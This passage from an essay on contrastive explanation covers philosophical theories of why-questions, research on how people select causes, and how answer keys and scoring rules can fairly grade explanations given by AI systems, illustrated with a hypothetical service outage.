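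Gijsbers argues that the contrastive question lets the answerer assume it was one play or the other. A defender of the conjunctive theory could allow the same assumption in the two separate questions, but then the theory would no longer reduce contrastive explanation to something simpler. It would also no longer need two explanations, because once it is given that either P or Q happened, explaining why P happened already explains why Q didn't. He considers this decisive, and it does seem to refute the simple version of the theory. A milder version survives, in which a contrastive answer is one part of a fuller answer to the bare question. The two sides would then differ mainly over whether to call that part an explanation.

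The choice of theory affects marking. A grader who strictly follows the conjunctive theory would reject a preference for contemporary plays as an answer to "why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?", because it leaves "why *Jumpers*?" unanswered. On Carroll's version, the grader would accept it for the contrast but would then have to accept it for the bare question too. On Lipton's and Gijsbers's view, the grader can mark it right for the contrast and incomplete for the bare question. This policy is better because it lets an answer's mark change with the foil.

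The outage is different, because its foils are cases that could have turned out the same way as the fact. Gijsbers thinks much of the dispute comes from confusing such comparisons with contrast classes, whose members exclude one another. What he calls a *contrast of parallels* joins two or more ordinary why-questions that meet three requirements:

- The questions have the same set of possible outcomes, such as getting paresis or not getting it.
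- The outcomes that actually occurred are different.
- One generalization, applied to each case in turn, can explain them all.

Gijsbers agrees with the conjunctive theory that there are two things to explain in parallels, so under either view a grader would check both Monday and Tuesday. The two views differ about marking only when the foil excludes the fact.

The wording of a question doesn't always show which sort it is. "Why did Jones, rather than Smith, win first prize in the essay competition?" is worded like the question about paresis, but only one person can win first prize, so applying one rule once is enough to answer it. The best essay wins, and Jones's was better than Smith's. If the committee could have given both of them a prize, a grader would also want to know why Smith didn't get one. Lipton notes that people often ask such questions without assuming that there is only one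 prize, so the grader may have to check whether there was.

Parallels are harder to grade when chance is involved. Only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and few of them do, so Jones, who doesn't have syphilis, can't get it, but Smith could have syphilis and never get it. Gijsbers thinks syphilis still explains Smith's paresis. For readers who disagree, he offers a weaker standard, under which an answer only has to explain one of the two cases and leave room for an explanation of the other. Suppose a service crashes on Tuesday in one region because its new configuration has a bug that causes a crash once in a thousand days. Another region has the old configuration, which lacks the bug. "This region had the new configuration" fully explains why the other region escaped that crash. Under the weaker standard, that answer is satisfactory even if nobody can explain why the crash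 happened on Tuesday.

### When one answer covers another question

It would save work if an answer to one contrast automatically answered another. Gijsbers gives a rule for this. Any explanation of why P′ rather than Q′ also explains why P rather than Q if both of these hold:

- P′ → P (the first fact implies the second)
- Q → Q′ (the second foil implies the first)

The arrow means "implies." Going to *Candide* implies going to a play, so an explanation of why he went to *Candide* rather than reading a book also explains why he went to a play rather than reading a book. Rereading *Gravity's Rainbow* implies reading a book, so an explanation of why he went to *Jumpers* rather than reading a book also explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than rereading *Gravity's Rainbow*. The rule allows an explanation to move to a less specific fact or a more specific foil, but not to a more specific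 fact or a less specific foil.

Under the rule, an explanation of why the service failed rather than staying up also explains why it failed rather than slowing down, because running slowly is one way of staying up. But "traffic rose" seems a poor answer to the question about slowing down, since high traffic could just as well have slowed the service. Gijsbers distinguishes giving an explanation from giving relevant information. A full explanation of the failure has to rule out every way of staying up, including running slowly. "Traffic rose" is only relevant information, which under the rule need not carry over to the second question. Most answers that people and AI systems give are of this shorter kind, so a grader who changes the foil should run the difference test again.

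### Whether anything can explain anything

The difference test works only if the grader can tell when one thing really depends on another. Van Fraassen's triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ leaves that to the relevance relation R, but his formal definition puts no limits on what R can be. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that anything could then explain anything.

Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, reproduces Kitcher's short argument for this. Take any two true statements, A and B. Let B be the topic, and let the contrast class X contain B and not-B. Then define R so that it links A, and nothing else, to this topic and contrast class:

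R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}

An answer is relevant if the relation R links it to the question, so if R links only A to "Why B?", A is the only direct answer. If A is "Lima is the capital of Peru" and B is "the service failed," then the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru explains the outage. Kitcher and Salmon's more natural example asks why John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, rather than on another date. If R is astral influence, a true description of the stars and planets would count as an answer.

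Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this misreads van Fraassen. In an informal passage of his book, he says that a factor must be scientifically relevant before it can be relevant to an explanation, and that context only narrows down the scientifically relevant factors. Since astral influence is not part of accepted science, the right response to the Kennedy question is to reject it. The private beliefs of the person asking or answering don't count either. In one of Lloyd and Anderson's examples, someone asks whether smoking history explains why one person in a group developed lung cancer. A man who thinks smoking is irrelevant because a tarot reader told him so has no grounds for rejecting the question.

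This reply handles the examples of the stars and the capital of Peru. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes, it relies mostly on whatever current science accepts to separate explanations from other statements. That is little help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Lloyd and Anderson would answer that we have no better way to find out what depends on what. Kitcher and Salmon want an objective relation in the world, and they think van Fraassen can't supply one without giving up his view that explanatory power is not a further objective virtue of theories.

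A grader can leave that dispute open and still require that if the cited cause had been different, the fact, or at least its probability, would have been different too. Lima being Peru's capital doesn't meet this requirement, because the service would still have failed if the capital had been Cusco. The structural model already includes the requirement, since condition 2 is about what an intervention would have done.

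Dependence also has a direction. In a story by van Fraassen, a guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow, and his host explains that he had the tower built 175 feet high. A maid tells the guest that the host really chose the height so that the shadow would reach a certain terrace every evening. Van Fraassen takes this to show that a shadow can explain the height of a tower in the right context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the critics' response that the host's *desire* for the shadow explains the height, rather than the shadow itself. The critics seem right, because the tower doesn't get taller when the shadow lengthens as the sun sinks.

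An AI system could easily make this mistake when explaining an outage. Suppose it says, "The service failed because the error rate shot up." The error rate did shoot up, there were no such errors on Monday, and an engineer could even infer the failure from the errors. But if the failure caused the errors, suppressing the error messages would have left the service just as broken. An answer that cites a symptom can pass a quick comparison between Monday and the day of the outage, so the grader has to check whether the cited event caused the failure or resulted from it.

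Statistics can also mislead by hiding a more relevant factor. Van Fraassen describes a university where each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. The university as a whole therefore admitted women at a lower rate than men, which makes "Janet is a woman" look like an explanation of why Janet was turned down. But once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Van Fraassen concludes that "Janet applied in history" is a much more telling answer and makes the first one irrelevant.

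A good answer also doesn't have to make the fact more likely. In an example with made-up numbers, van Fraassen starts with a fact that has a probability of 9.9% and nine equally probable alternatives. After the answer, the fact's probability falls to 9%, but each alternative's falls below 0.1%. The fact is slightly less likely than before, but it is now far more likely than any of the alternatives. A grader who asked only whether the cause raised the probability of the fact would reject this answer.

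The asker's interests still matter, but only in choosing the contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that traditional theories of explanation can easily accept this role for interests. It reads van Fraassen as making a claim that is harder to accept, that interests also help decide whether a cause explains a fact once the question is fully specified. There's little reason to accept that claim for causal questions like the engineer's. The engineer may choose to ask about Monday or about the other region, but if the question is about Monday, the configuration isn't the answer, whatever anyone's interests are.

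## Choosing among causes that all pass

Even with a fixed foil, more than one cause can pass the difference test. Suppose the engineer compares Tuesday's outage with a day last month instead of with Monday. Traffic was lower that day, and the service still had its old configuration. Undoing either change would have kept the service up on Tuesday, so both "traffic rose" and "the new configuration had cut capacity" are relevant causes. A short answer may mention only one of them. Choosing which true causes to mention is called *causal selection*, and people do it in fairly predictable ways.

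### What people prefer to cite

When an outcome needed several causes, people tend to pick the most abnormal one. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a story from earlier research about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but they are less inclined to say so when the story allows professors to take pens. Professors typically take the pens in both versions, so the rule explains the difference in people's answers. "Abnormal" therefore covers breaking a rule as well as being unusual.

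An abnormal cause also changes how people see the other causes. In another story, a motion detector goes off when two people are in a room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. People consider Suzy less of a cause if Billy wasn't supposed to be there.

The preference reverses when either cause alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. People then see the more normal cause as more important. Icard and colleagues predicted this reversal and confirmed it in two experiments.

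Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, measured both patterns with a simple game. Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar only if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right, which he does. The researchers asked 999 people how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused him to win. They varied the shares of green and blue balls from 10% to 100%, and most participants rated five of the 100 combinations. Agreement rose as green balls became rarer and fell as blue balls became rarer. When every ball in the left box was green, average agreement was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trend in the other conditions predicted at least 0.41.

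In a second experiment with 1,013 people, either ball was enough to win, and Joe again drew both. This time agreement fell as green balls became rarer. It also fell slightly as blue balls became more common, which earlier studies had not found.

Icard and colleagues explain these patterns by supposing that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and imagine likely alternatives more often. If they imagine Joe without the green ball, they check whether the ball was necessary. If they imagine him with it, they check whether it would have been sufficient. In Morris and colleagues' simplified version, *g* is the probability of drawing green and *b* the probability of drawing blue:

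- both needed: strength = (1 − *g*) × 1 + *g* × *b* = 1 − *g*(1 − *b*)
- either enough: strength = (1 − *g*) × 0 + *g* × 1 = *g*

If *g* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.4, the first formula gives 0.58, while people's average rating was 0.47. Across all 100 combinations, the formulas' predictions correlated with people's ratings at .73 when Joe needed both balls and .64 when either was enough. Neither formula predicts the sharp drop in ratings for a cause that was certain to happen. The second also leaves out *b*, so it can't explain the effect of the blue balls.

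Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, summarize research showing that people also tend to cite actions rather than omissions, and later events rather than earlier ones unless an earlier event determined what happened next. A grader with these habits might prefer "the company changed the configuration" to "nobody set up a standby server" even when both pass the difference test.

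An answer can also cite two causes together, and people don't seem to judge the pair by adding up their ratings of each cause. In an experiment in *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026), 356 people saw a player draw a colored ball from each of three urns, with chances of 5%, 50% and 95%. The player needed two colored balls to win. Participants rated the 5% and 95% draws about equally as causes, so adding or averaging the single ratings would predict about equal ratings for the 5% and 50% pair and the 50% and 95% pair. Yet they rated the 50% and 95% pair higher. A grader can check separately whether each cause in an answer is true, but should judge how well the causes explain the outcome together.

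Psychologists disagree about why norms have these effects. Some attribute them to how people think about causes in general, while others think people are really assigning blame or following conversational conventions. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia made opposing causal judgments about those who performed them. So two graders could agree on every fact about a case and still choose different causes because their values differ.

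### A model of the most useful answer

Harding and colleagues suggest that these preferences make sense if the speaker is trying to help the listener. Their model has a listener, Bob, who asks a why-question, and a speaker, Alice, who knows the answer. In their main example, a house with a thatched roof has caught fire during a drought.

Bob knows that the roof was thatched and that there was a drought, but not how fires start. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. "Because the roof was thatched" is true whenever the thatch was a cause of the fire, so it rules out only the possibility that drought alone matters, and Bob then gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. "Because there was a drought" similarly rules out only the possibility that thatch alone matters. If a fire needs both, the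 two answers are both true and equally informative.

Alice chooses the answer that will help Bob most, after subtracting a penalty for longer or more obscure answers. When she doesn't know why Bob wants the information, the model substitutes a "manipulation game" for his actual purpose. In this game, Bob picks one factor to change, and his score is the probability that changing it would change whether a similar house catches fire.

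The paper leaves the probabilities as symbols, so suppose that 20% of houses have thatched roofs and that there is a drought 70% of the time, independently of the roof. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only during a drought, so the roof scores 0.7. Changing the drought makes a difference only if the roof is thatched, so the drought scores 0.2. If either is enough for a fire, the roof scores 0.3 because changing it matters only when there is no drought, and the drought scores 0.8 because changing it matters only when the roof isn't thatched.

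After hearing about the thatch, Bob expects to score (1 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 2/3 by changing the roof and (0 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 1/3 by changing the drought, so he picks the roof. After hearing about the drought, he picks the drought for the same reason. Without an answer, he expects 1/2 from each and has no reason to prefer either.

| How fires really start | Bob's score if Alice cites the thatch | If she cites the drought | If she says nothing |
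| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fire needs both | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Either is enough | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Alice should cite the rarer cause if a fire needs both and the more common one if either is enough, as people tend to do. In the model, the goodness of an explanation is Bob's score with it minus his score without it. If a fire needs both causes, citing the thatch has a goodness of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, and citing the drought has a goodness of −0.25. So a true answer can leave Bob worse off than no answer. Naming both causes would also lead him to pick the roof, so he would score 0.7 again, but the explanation would be longer.

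In the full model, Bob can also consider why Alice chose her answer. If he knows that thatched roofs are rarer than droughts and Alice cites the thatch, he can infer that "either is enough" is probably wrong, because if it were right, she would have cited the drought. This doesn't change the scores in the table.

This reasoning also explains how an answer can help by naming something the listener already knew. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If Alice has time to mention only one cause and says "because you were late," Bob can infer that the birthday isn't the problem. A grader who gave no credit for familiar information would miss how this answer helped Bob.

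The model is better at explaining which of two causes people choose than how they rate a single cause. Bob's score for changing one factor depends only on how common the *other* factor is, whereas Morris and colleagues' participants also cared about how rare the cause itself was. The examples also assume that Alice knows all the facts and wants only to help.

### Whether a less helpful cause is still correct

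Suppose a fire needs both thatch and drought, and someone asks why this house burned when a tiled house in a rainy region didn't. A system answers, "Because there was a drought." Philosophers disagree about whether this answer is a correct explanation that could be more helpful or a less successful explanation.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens describes an explanation in the basic sense as "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered." He compares a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate explanations to an astronomer who studies how the atmosphere distorts starlight. Studying the distortion helps the astronomer see the stars, but the stars don't depend on it. David Lewis similarly thought that *the* explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causal history, and that the answers people actually give are parts of that truth. On this view, the drought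 answer is correct even if Bob needed to hear about the roof. A grader should give it full marks for correctness and record its helpfulness separately.

Van Fraassen, Potochnik, and Harding and colleagues all think that an explanation's success depends partly on its audience. Potochnik (2016), in *Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of vampire bats, which share blood with others that failed to feed that night. Biologists might ask why the bats share selectively rather than not at all. One answer is that sharing evolved because bats that share get help when they go hungry. Another would describe how the trait passes between generations, through genes or learning. Both answers address the same fact and foil, but a biologist interested in natural selection wants the first, and one interested in inheritance wants the second.

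A follower of Strevens could reply that the two biologists are asking different questions. Potochnik thinks they are asking about the same trait and the same alternative but are interested in different influences on that trait. Whoever is right, the example shows that writing down the fact and foil may not settle which answer a grader should prefer. Potochnik also argues that combining the two answers would make a worse explanation for either biologist, because details about inheritance would suggest that the benefit of sharing depends on them. That seems too strong, since whoever writes the combined answer could add that it doesn't.

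In Harding and colleagues' more moderate version, Bob's needs don't affect whether "because there was a drought" is true, but they do affect how good an explanation it is. They apply this to Hanson's road accident, where the physician and the barrister cite different parts of the same causal story because they usually speak to different audiences. If the physician had seen the crash and were testifying about whether the driver was distracted, citing the victim's internal injuries would be unhelpful, even from a physician.

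A grader who thinks correctness depends partly on the audience would lower the drought answer's mark, perhaps to half. A grader who follows Strevens would give it full marks, even though the two agree about the fire. Giving separate marks for correctness and helpfulness avoids this disagreement. Anyone who thinks correctness depends on the audience can combine the two marks later, but nobody can recover them from a combined mark.

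To mark helpfulness, a grader needs to know what the asker already knows and what they want to do. If Bob owns a thatched house nearby and is deciding whether to replace the roof, he needs to know that thatch can cause fires. If he is deciding whether to move somewhere without droughts, he needs to know about the drought, even though the thatch is rarer. When nobody knows the asker's plans, a grader can ask which cause would be most worth changing in similar cases, as in the manipulation game.

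### How closely language models match people

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, compared language models with people on 144 stories from 20 psychology papers. In one story, Suzy is on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy climbs on although he isn't supposed to, and the horse breaks. The question is whether Billy caused it to break. The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story and labeled it "yes," "no" or, if 40% to 60% of people said yes, "ambiguous." Of the models, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the stories. Always answering "no" would have matched about 35%. The models also weighed factors such as norms and omissions differently from people.

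People were nearly evenly split on 46 of the 144 stories, so a single correct answer would have been misleading for about a third of the stories. Nie and colleagues avoid calling agreement with people "accuracy," because closer agreement isn't necessarily better. A judge model that copied people's causal judgments perfectly would also copy the influence of their moral views.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger test of 1,093 questions, called HCR-Bench, by cleaning up an existing set of stories and having GPT-4o write new versions of them. They also developed a method in which a model first identifies which events were necessary or sufficient, which broke a norm and which were intentional, then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. The method consistently brought models' answers closer to people's. But every question has a single yes-or-no answer, so the test can't measure whether a model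 recognizes that people would disagree.

Other recent studies mostly test causal *inference*, or working out how likely one event is given others. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on problems where two causes can produce the same effect. GPT-4o and Claude came closest to the rules of probability. For example, when told that one cause was present, they rated the other less likely. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to more than 20 models. A model could do well on these problems and still, when given all the causes, cite a different one from the one people would choose. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its result on the merry-go-round and similar stories is weak evidence of how current models select causes.

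### Which explanations users prefer

Harding and colleagues' model suggests that a short answer citing the right cause can be as useful as a full list. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested how people rate short and full explanations of automated decisions. They analyzed responses from 698 US adults surveyed in 2022. Each person read one of six scenarios, such as a loan denial, a medical diagnosis or a movie recommendation, and ranked six styles of explanation for it.

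People rated the style that listed all the causes highest overall for trust, usefulness, understanding, completeness and general preference. They found it harder to pick out the important information in these explanations than in most of the shorter ones, but still felt they understood the decision better.

For the loan denial, by contrast, the most popular explanations were that the applicant could have been granted a loan if they had been employed with a certain income, and a comparison with a customer whose loan the bank had approved. This fits the idea that selecting causes helps most when the listener has a clear goal, here to get a loan, although the study didn't test this. For a driving app that predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the user's usual trip did about as well as the full list.

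People also differed about which comparisons they wanted. Of the 77 who commented on this, 13 disliked comparisons of any kind and 14 disliked comparisons with other people, while others liked comparisons with somebody similar. 135 participants based their preferences partly on whether an explanation mentioned factors they already considered important or irrelevant, such as income in a loan decision. The participants were judging written scenarios and could not check whether the explanations were true. Ratings like theirs can help with a helpfulness mark, but an explanation could score well just by citing the causes people expect.

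## Writing an answer key and scoring against it

User ratings can't show whether an explanation is true, so large tests usually rely on an answer key. A key for why-questions can hold one reference answer per question, a list of answers where matching any one counts, or a list grouped by foil. The table shows how each kind of key would score three answers to the engineer who compares Tuesday's outage with Monday.

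| Answer | One reference ("traffic rose") | List, any match counts | List sorted by foil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic rose | Right | Right | True and relevant |
| The new configuration had cut capacity | Wrong | Right | True, but for another foil |
| Hackers broke in | Wrong | Wrong | False |

Only the sorted list tells all three apart.

### One reference answer

Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2022) built the *WikiWhy* key, which has one answer per question, by searching well-reviewed Wikipedia articles for phrases such as "because" and "due to." Crowdworkers then turned each cause and effect into a question and its answer, which gave 9,406 pairs. They were instructed to write questions that nobody would need to clarify, with full names and details of time and place. Those details identify the river or person a question is about, but they don't specify the foil, and the key contains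 whichever cause the Wikipedia sentence happened to mention.

This matters most when a system has to come up with the cause itself. Ho and colleagues asked GPT-3 to explain how a cause led to its effect, and student judges found 66% of the explanations correct. When GPT-3 got only the question and had to supply the cause too, the figure fell to 14%, although the judges still found the reasoning valid 72% of the time. Ho and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty lay in producing the right initial answer, and they mention "incorrect or alternative starting points." An alternative starting point could be another true cause, but the results don't show how often that happened.

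A single reference answer works better when the cause is given. For explanations of a given cause and effect, the judges' ratings of correctness correlated strongly (.82) with their ratings of similarity to the reference.

### A list in which any match counts

CommonWhy, which Toroghi and colleagues published in May 2026, allows several answers to each of its 15,000 questions. The researchers started with general rules, such as that people don't need a visa for an event in a country that exempts their nationality. They took some rules from older datasets and had GPT-5.1 write more, keeping only the new ones that two people both considered valid. They then turned the rules into question templates and filled them with real people, places and events from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so each question came with at least one answer.

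But particular people can have additional reasons. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to travel to the UK. Her German citizenship, her diplomatic status and her UK citizenship are each correct answers in the key. Two annotators separately examined the relevant Wikidata facts to find such extra causes, and the key includes only those that both found.

GPT-4o judged each response and marked it correct if it was logically equivalent to at least one answer in the key. The researchers also computed BERTScore, which measures how similar a response is to a reference text, using the closest reference for each response.

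| Model | Correct, lesser-known subjects | Correct, well-known subjects | BERTScore F1, lesser-known subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% | 0.289 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% | 0.323 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest text similarity but was correct less often than o3 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 lost the most on BERTScore precision, which falls when a response includes material missing from the reference (0.07, compared with 0.28 for Gemini). So the measure probably penalized GPT-5.1 for including more than the answer key. Text similarity is a poor substitute for checking the cause. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

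Some answers that GPT-4o marked wrong may also have been true causes missing from the key. Suppose each annotator finds a true cause with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Both find it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the key keeps only 64% of the extra causes. If a question has two extra causes, the chance that both get into the key is about 41%. In practice, both annotators will tend to find the obvious causes, so the key is likely to lack the less obvious ones, which a strong system may be especially likely to name.

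The rule does keep false causes out of the answer key. The table compares it with two alternatives, assuming that each annotator also accepts a given false cause with probability 0.1.

| A cause enters the key if | True causes kept | False causes kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both of two annotators find it | 64% | 1% |
| At least two of three find it | 90% | 3% |
| Either of two finds it | 96% | 19% |

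Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 12*, used the majority judgment of three annotators for a competition about the causes of news events. They showed the annotators candidate causes from a timeline, so the annotators only had to recognize a cause, which is easier than thinking of one. CommonWhy's procedure could get a similar benefit if its two annotators pooled their findings and then both checked the combined list.

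### A list sorted by foil

Even a complete list of correct answers can't show which question an answer addresses. A key can instead sort answers by interpretation, as *AmbigQA* (2020) does for other ambiguous questions. It pairs each answer with a slightly edited version of the question, for which only that answer is correct. For a why-question, the edit would add the foil. But the one-to-one pairing is too strict here, because a comparison can have two relevant causes, as when the engineer compares Tuesday with a day last month. A key sorted by foil should therefore allow several causes under one foil and the same cause under several foils.

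*CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing model for such a key. For each of 200 ambiguous questions, it lists the conditions, the correct answer under each one, and the passages that support that answer. It gives one score for the conditions a system identifies and another for its answers. In a test of explanations, the condition would be the foil, so a system could get credit for naming a sensible comparison even if it got the cause wrong.

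Sorting takes work. The 575 ambiguous questions that Su and Cardie used break down into 2,460 specific ones, or about 4.3 each. Li and colleagues estimate that a person needs 15 to 20 minutes to write the entry for one complex question, or 5 to 7 minutes on average to correct a draft by GPT-4o. At those rates, 100 questions would take 25 to 33 hours by hand and 8 to 12 with drafts. However, reviewers may not notice a foil that the draft leaves out.

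The list also has to stop somewhere. Questions in AmbigQA have up to 46 interpretations, and *ASQA* (2022), a dataset built from them, drops questions with more than six. A why-question can have any number of foils, but if the question states one, the key needs only that one. For "Why did the service fail on Tuesday when it stayed up on Monday?", the entry can list the relevant cause (traffic) and, separately, the other true causes (the configuration and the missing standby), without saying which foils those would answer. A grader can then tell a true but irrelevant answer from a false one.

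### How the key can change the winner

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions, giving one cause per question. These numbers are invented.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant to the intended foil | 60 | 45 |
| True, but for another foil | 10 | 45 |
| False | 30 | 10 |
| **Score on a key sorted by foil** | **60** | **45** |
| **Score when any true cause counts** | **70** | **90** |

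A scores 60 and B scores 45 on the key sorted by foil, but when any true cause counts, A scores 70 and B scores 90. A key with one reference answer would give the same scores as the sorted key if its author always had the intended foil in mind, but it wouldn't show that 30 of A's wrong answers were false, compared with only 10 of B's.

Partial credit doesn't settle which system is better, because the ranking depends on how much credit is given. If a true answer to another foil earns a fraction *w* of a point, A scores 60 + 10*w* and B scores 45 + 45*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43, so B wins if *w* is a half and A wins if it is a third. It would be hard to justify either fraction well enough to base a ranking on it.

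It's better to report two figures: the share of answers that are true, and the share of the true answers that are relevant.

- System A: 70% true, and 86% of those relevant (60 of 70)
- System B: 90% true, and 50% of those relevant (45 of 90)

These figures show that A often gets the facts wrong, while B gives true causes but often answers a different question. B might stop doing this if it asked for the foil. Multiplying the two shares gives back the scores of 60 and 45. Reporting either share alone can mislead. For example, a system with one true, relevant answer and 99 false ones would score 100% on relevance among its true answers.

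### Correct answers that are missing from the key

All these figures depend on the key containing the true causes. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an incomplete key can distort scores on factual questions. The researchers collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 questions. Two people judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them or whether they were already in the key, and a third broke ties. The researchers then added the accepted answers to the key.

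The systems' accuracy rose by 24 percentage points on average. One version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, went from 12.6% to 71.4%, and another overtook the system that had ranked first. About half of the mismatches were only differences in wording, which a judge model can mostly handle. But a fifth came from questions that, like many why-questions, had more correct answers than the key listed. One example is a question that asked for an example of a government monopoly.

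Answer keys remain a problem when testing newer models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six physics benchmarks. The physicists traced 194 of 308 apparent model errors to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. These problems were supposed to have one definite answer, so keys for why-questions are unlikely to be more reliable.

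When an answer isn't in the key, someone should check it before the grader marks it wrong. If it turns out to be a true cause, it goes into the key under the right foil, and the grader re-marks every system's answers to that question. Similarly, AQA, a British exam board, amends its mark schemes when examiners meet before marking, so that the schemes cover what students actually wrote.

Some answers will stay disputed. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a simple way to handle them. The researchers pooled the original key with the answers from all the systems they were comparing, sorted the pool into "match," "no match" and "debatable," and removed the debatable answers from both the key and the systems' responses before scoring. Disputed answers then don't affect any system's score, but if there are many of them, the score covers only the easy part of the test.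 A report should therefore include the number of answers removed.

Sometimes an entry in the key is useless. The grading instructions in *Jarvis* (2026) include a separate mark for a reference answer that no correct answer could match. For a why-question, that mark would cover an entry that explains something that never happened. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a well-known exam for AI systems, similarly keeps 689 of 2,500 questions in an "uncertain" group instead of guessing at corrections.

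Checking only the answers marked wrong tends to bias scores upward, because it can find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked right. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which the model had failed every attempt. It makes sense to check a random sample of the answers marked right too.

An answer key doesn't need to list every correct answer if a program can test each answer directly, as in the causal-graph task from *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*. A program could also test answers against the equation for the invented outage, but few real events have such an equation, so most tests will still need a list.

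### Answers that list every cause

When any match counts, a system can score well by naming every cause it can think of. A third system that answered every question about the outage with "traffic rose, the configuration was new and there was no standby" would get full marks whatever the foil was, but the engineer would still have to work out which cause made the difference.

Exam boards have long had rules for extra answers. AQA (2023) warns students that if a question asks for two answers and they tick three boxes, the wrong tick cancels a correct one. WJEC takes off a mark for every extra tick in a multiple-choice question, with a minimum of zero. If the engineer's question asked for one cause, the answer with three causes would score zero under WJEC's rule, the same as "hackers broke in." That seems too harsh for an answer that contains the right cause and nothing false.

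Cao and colleagues scored their competition even more strictly. Each question had four options, and more than one could be correct. A team got 1 point for choosing exactly the correct options, 0.5 for choosing only some of them, and nothing if it chose any wrong option. Suppose a team is sure of one cause, thinks a second is correct with probability *q*, and has ruled out the other two. Leaving out the second gives an expected score of 1 − 0.5*q*, and including it gives *q*. Including it raises the expected score only if *q* is above 2/3.

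The teams became cautious, and many tuned their systems to select fewer options. In the practice data, 56% of questions had one correct answer and 44% had several. With that mix, a system that always named exactly one correct cause would score 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.78, the same as the team that placed tenth out of 19. This scoring discourages guessing, but when a question has three correct causes, a system that finds two of them scores no higher than one that finds only one.

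At the other extreme, the completeness score in *WinSyn* (2026) counts how many points from the reference an answer covers, and further correct information doesn't affect it. This is reasonable when the user wants everything that contributed to an outage, but it wouldn't penalize the third system at all.

For contrastive questions, the simplest solution is to tell systems how many causes to give. If the number has to stay open, the key can mark each cause as needed or merely acceptable. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) uses a scheme like this, labeling each piece of information "vital" or "okay." For the engineer, traffic would be vital, and the configuration would be okay as a background condition. An answer that lists all three causes side by side would count as true but get only partial credit for relevance.

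### Right answers with false details

An answer can name the right cause and still get something else wrong. Toroghi and colleagues split the responses that GPT-4o had marked correct into claims and checked each one against Wikidata, then Wikipedia if necessary. Responses from every model often contained false details, especially for lesser-known subjects. The correctness scores don't reflect this, because a response only had to match one answer in the key.

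Whether a grader notices such details depends on the direction of the check. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares several designs for judge models. One splits the reference into claims and checks whether each appears in the answer. It ignores the rest of the answer, so it can miss a false detail. Another splits the answer into claims and checks whether the reference supports each one. This catches false details, but it also flags true ones that the reference doesn't mention. A third design checks in both directions.

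*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) uses a grading prompt that rejects an answer if any statement in it contradicts the reference. But few statements contradict a short key entry such as "traffic rose". If a system says that traffic rose because of a television advertisement, the grader needs another source to check whether there was one.

When a grader finds a false detail, they can correct it and check whether the explanation still works. Traffic rose even if there was no advertisement, so that answer keeps its credit for the cause and gets a separate mark for the error. Suppose a system instead says, "The new configuration, installed on Tuesday morning, had cut capacity." Only the date is wrong, because the configuration was already in place on Monday. But with the date corrected, the answer no longer explains why the service stayed up on Monday, so it should get no credit for relevance.

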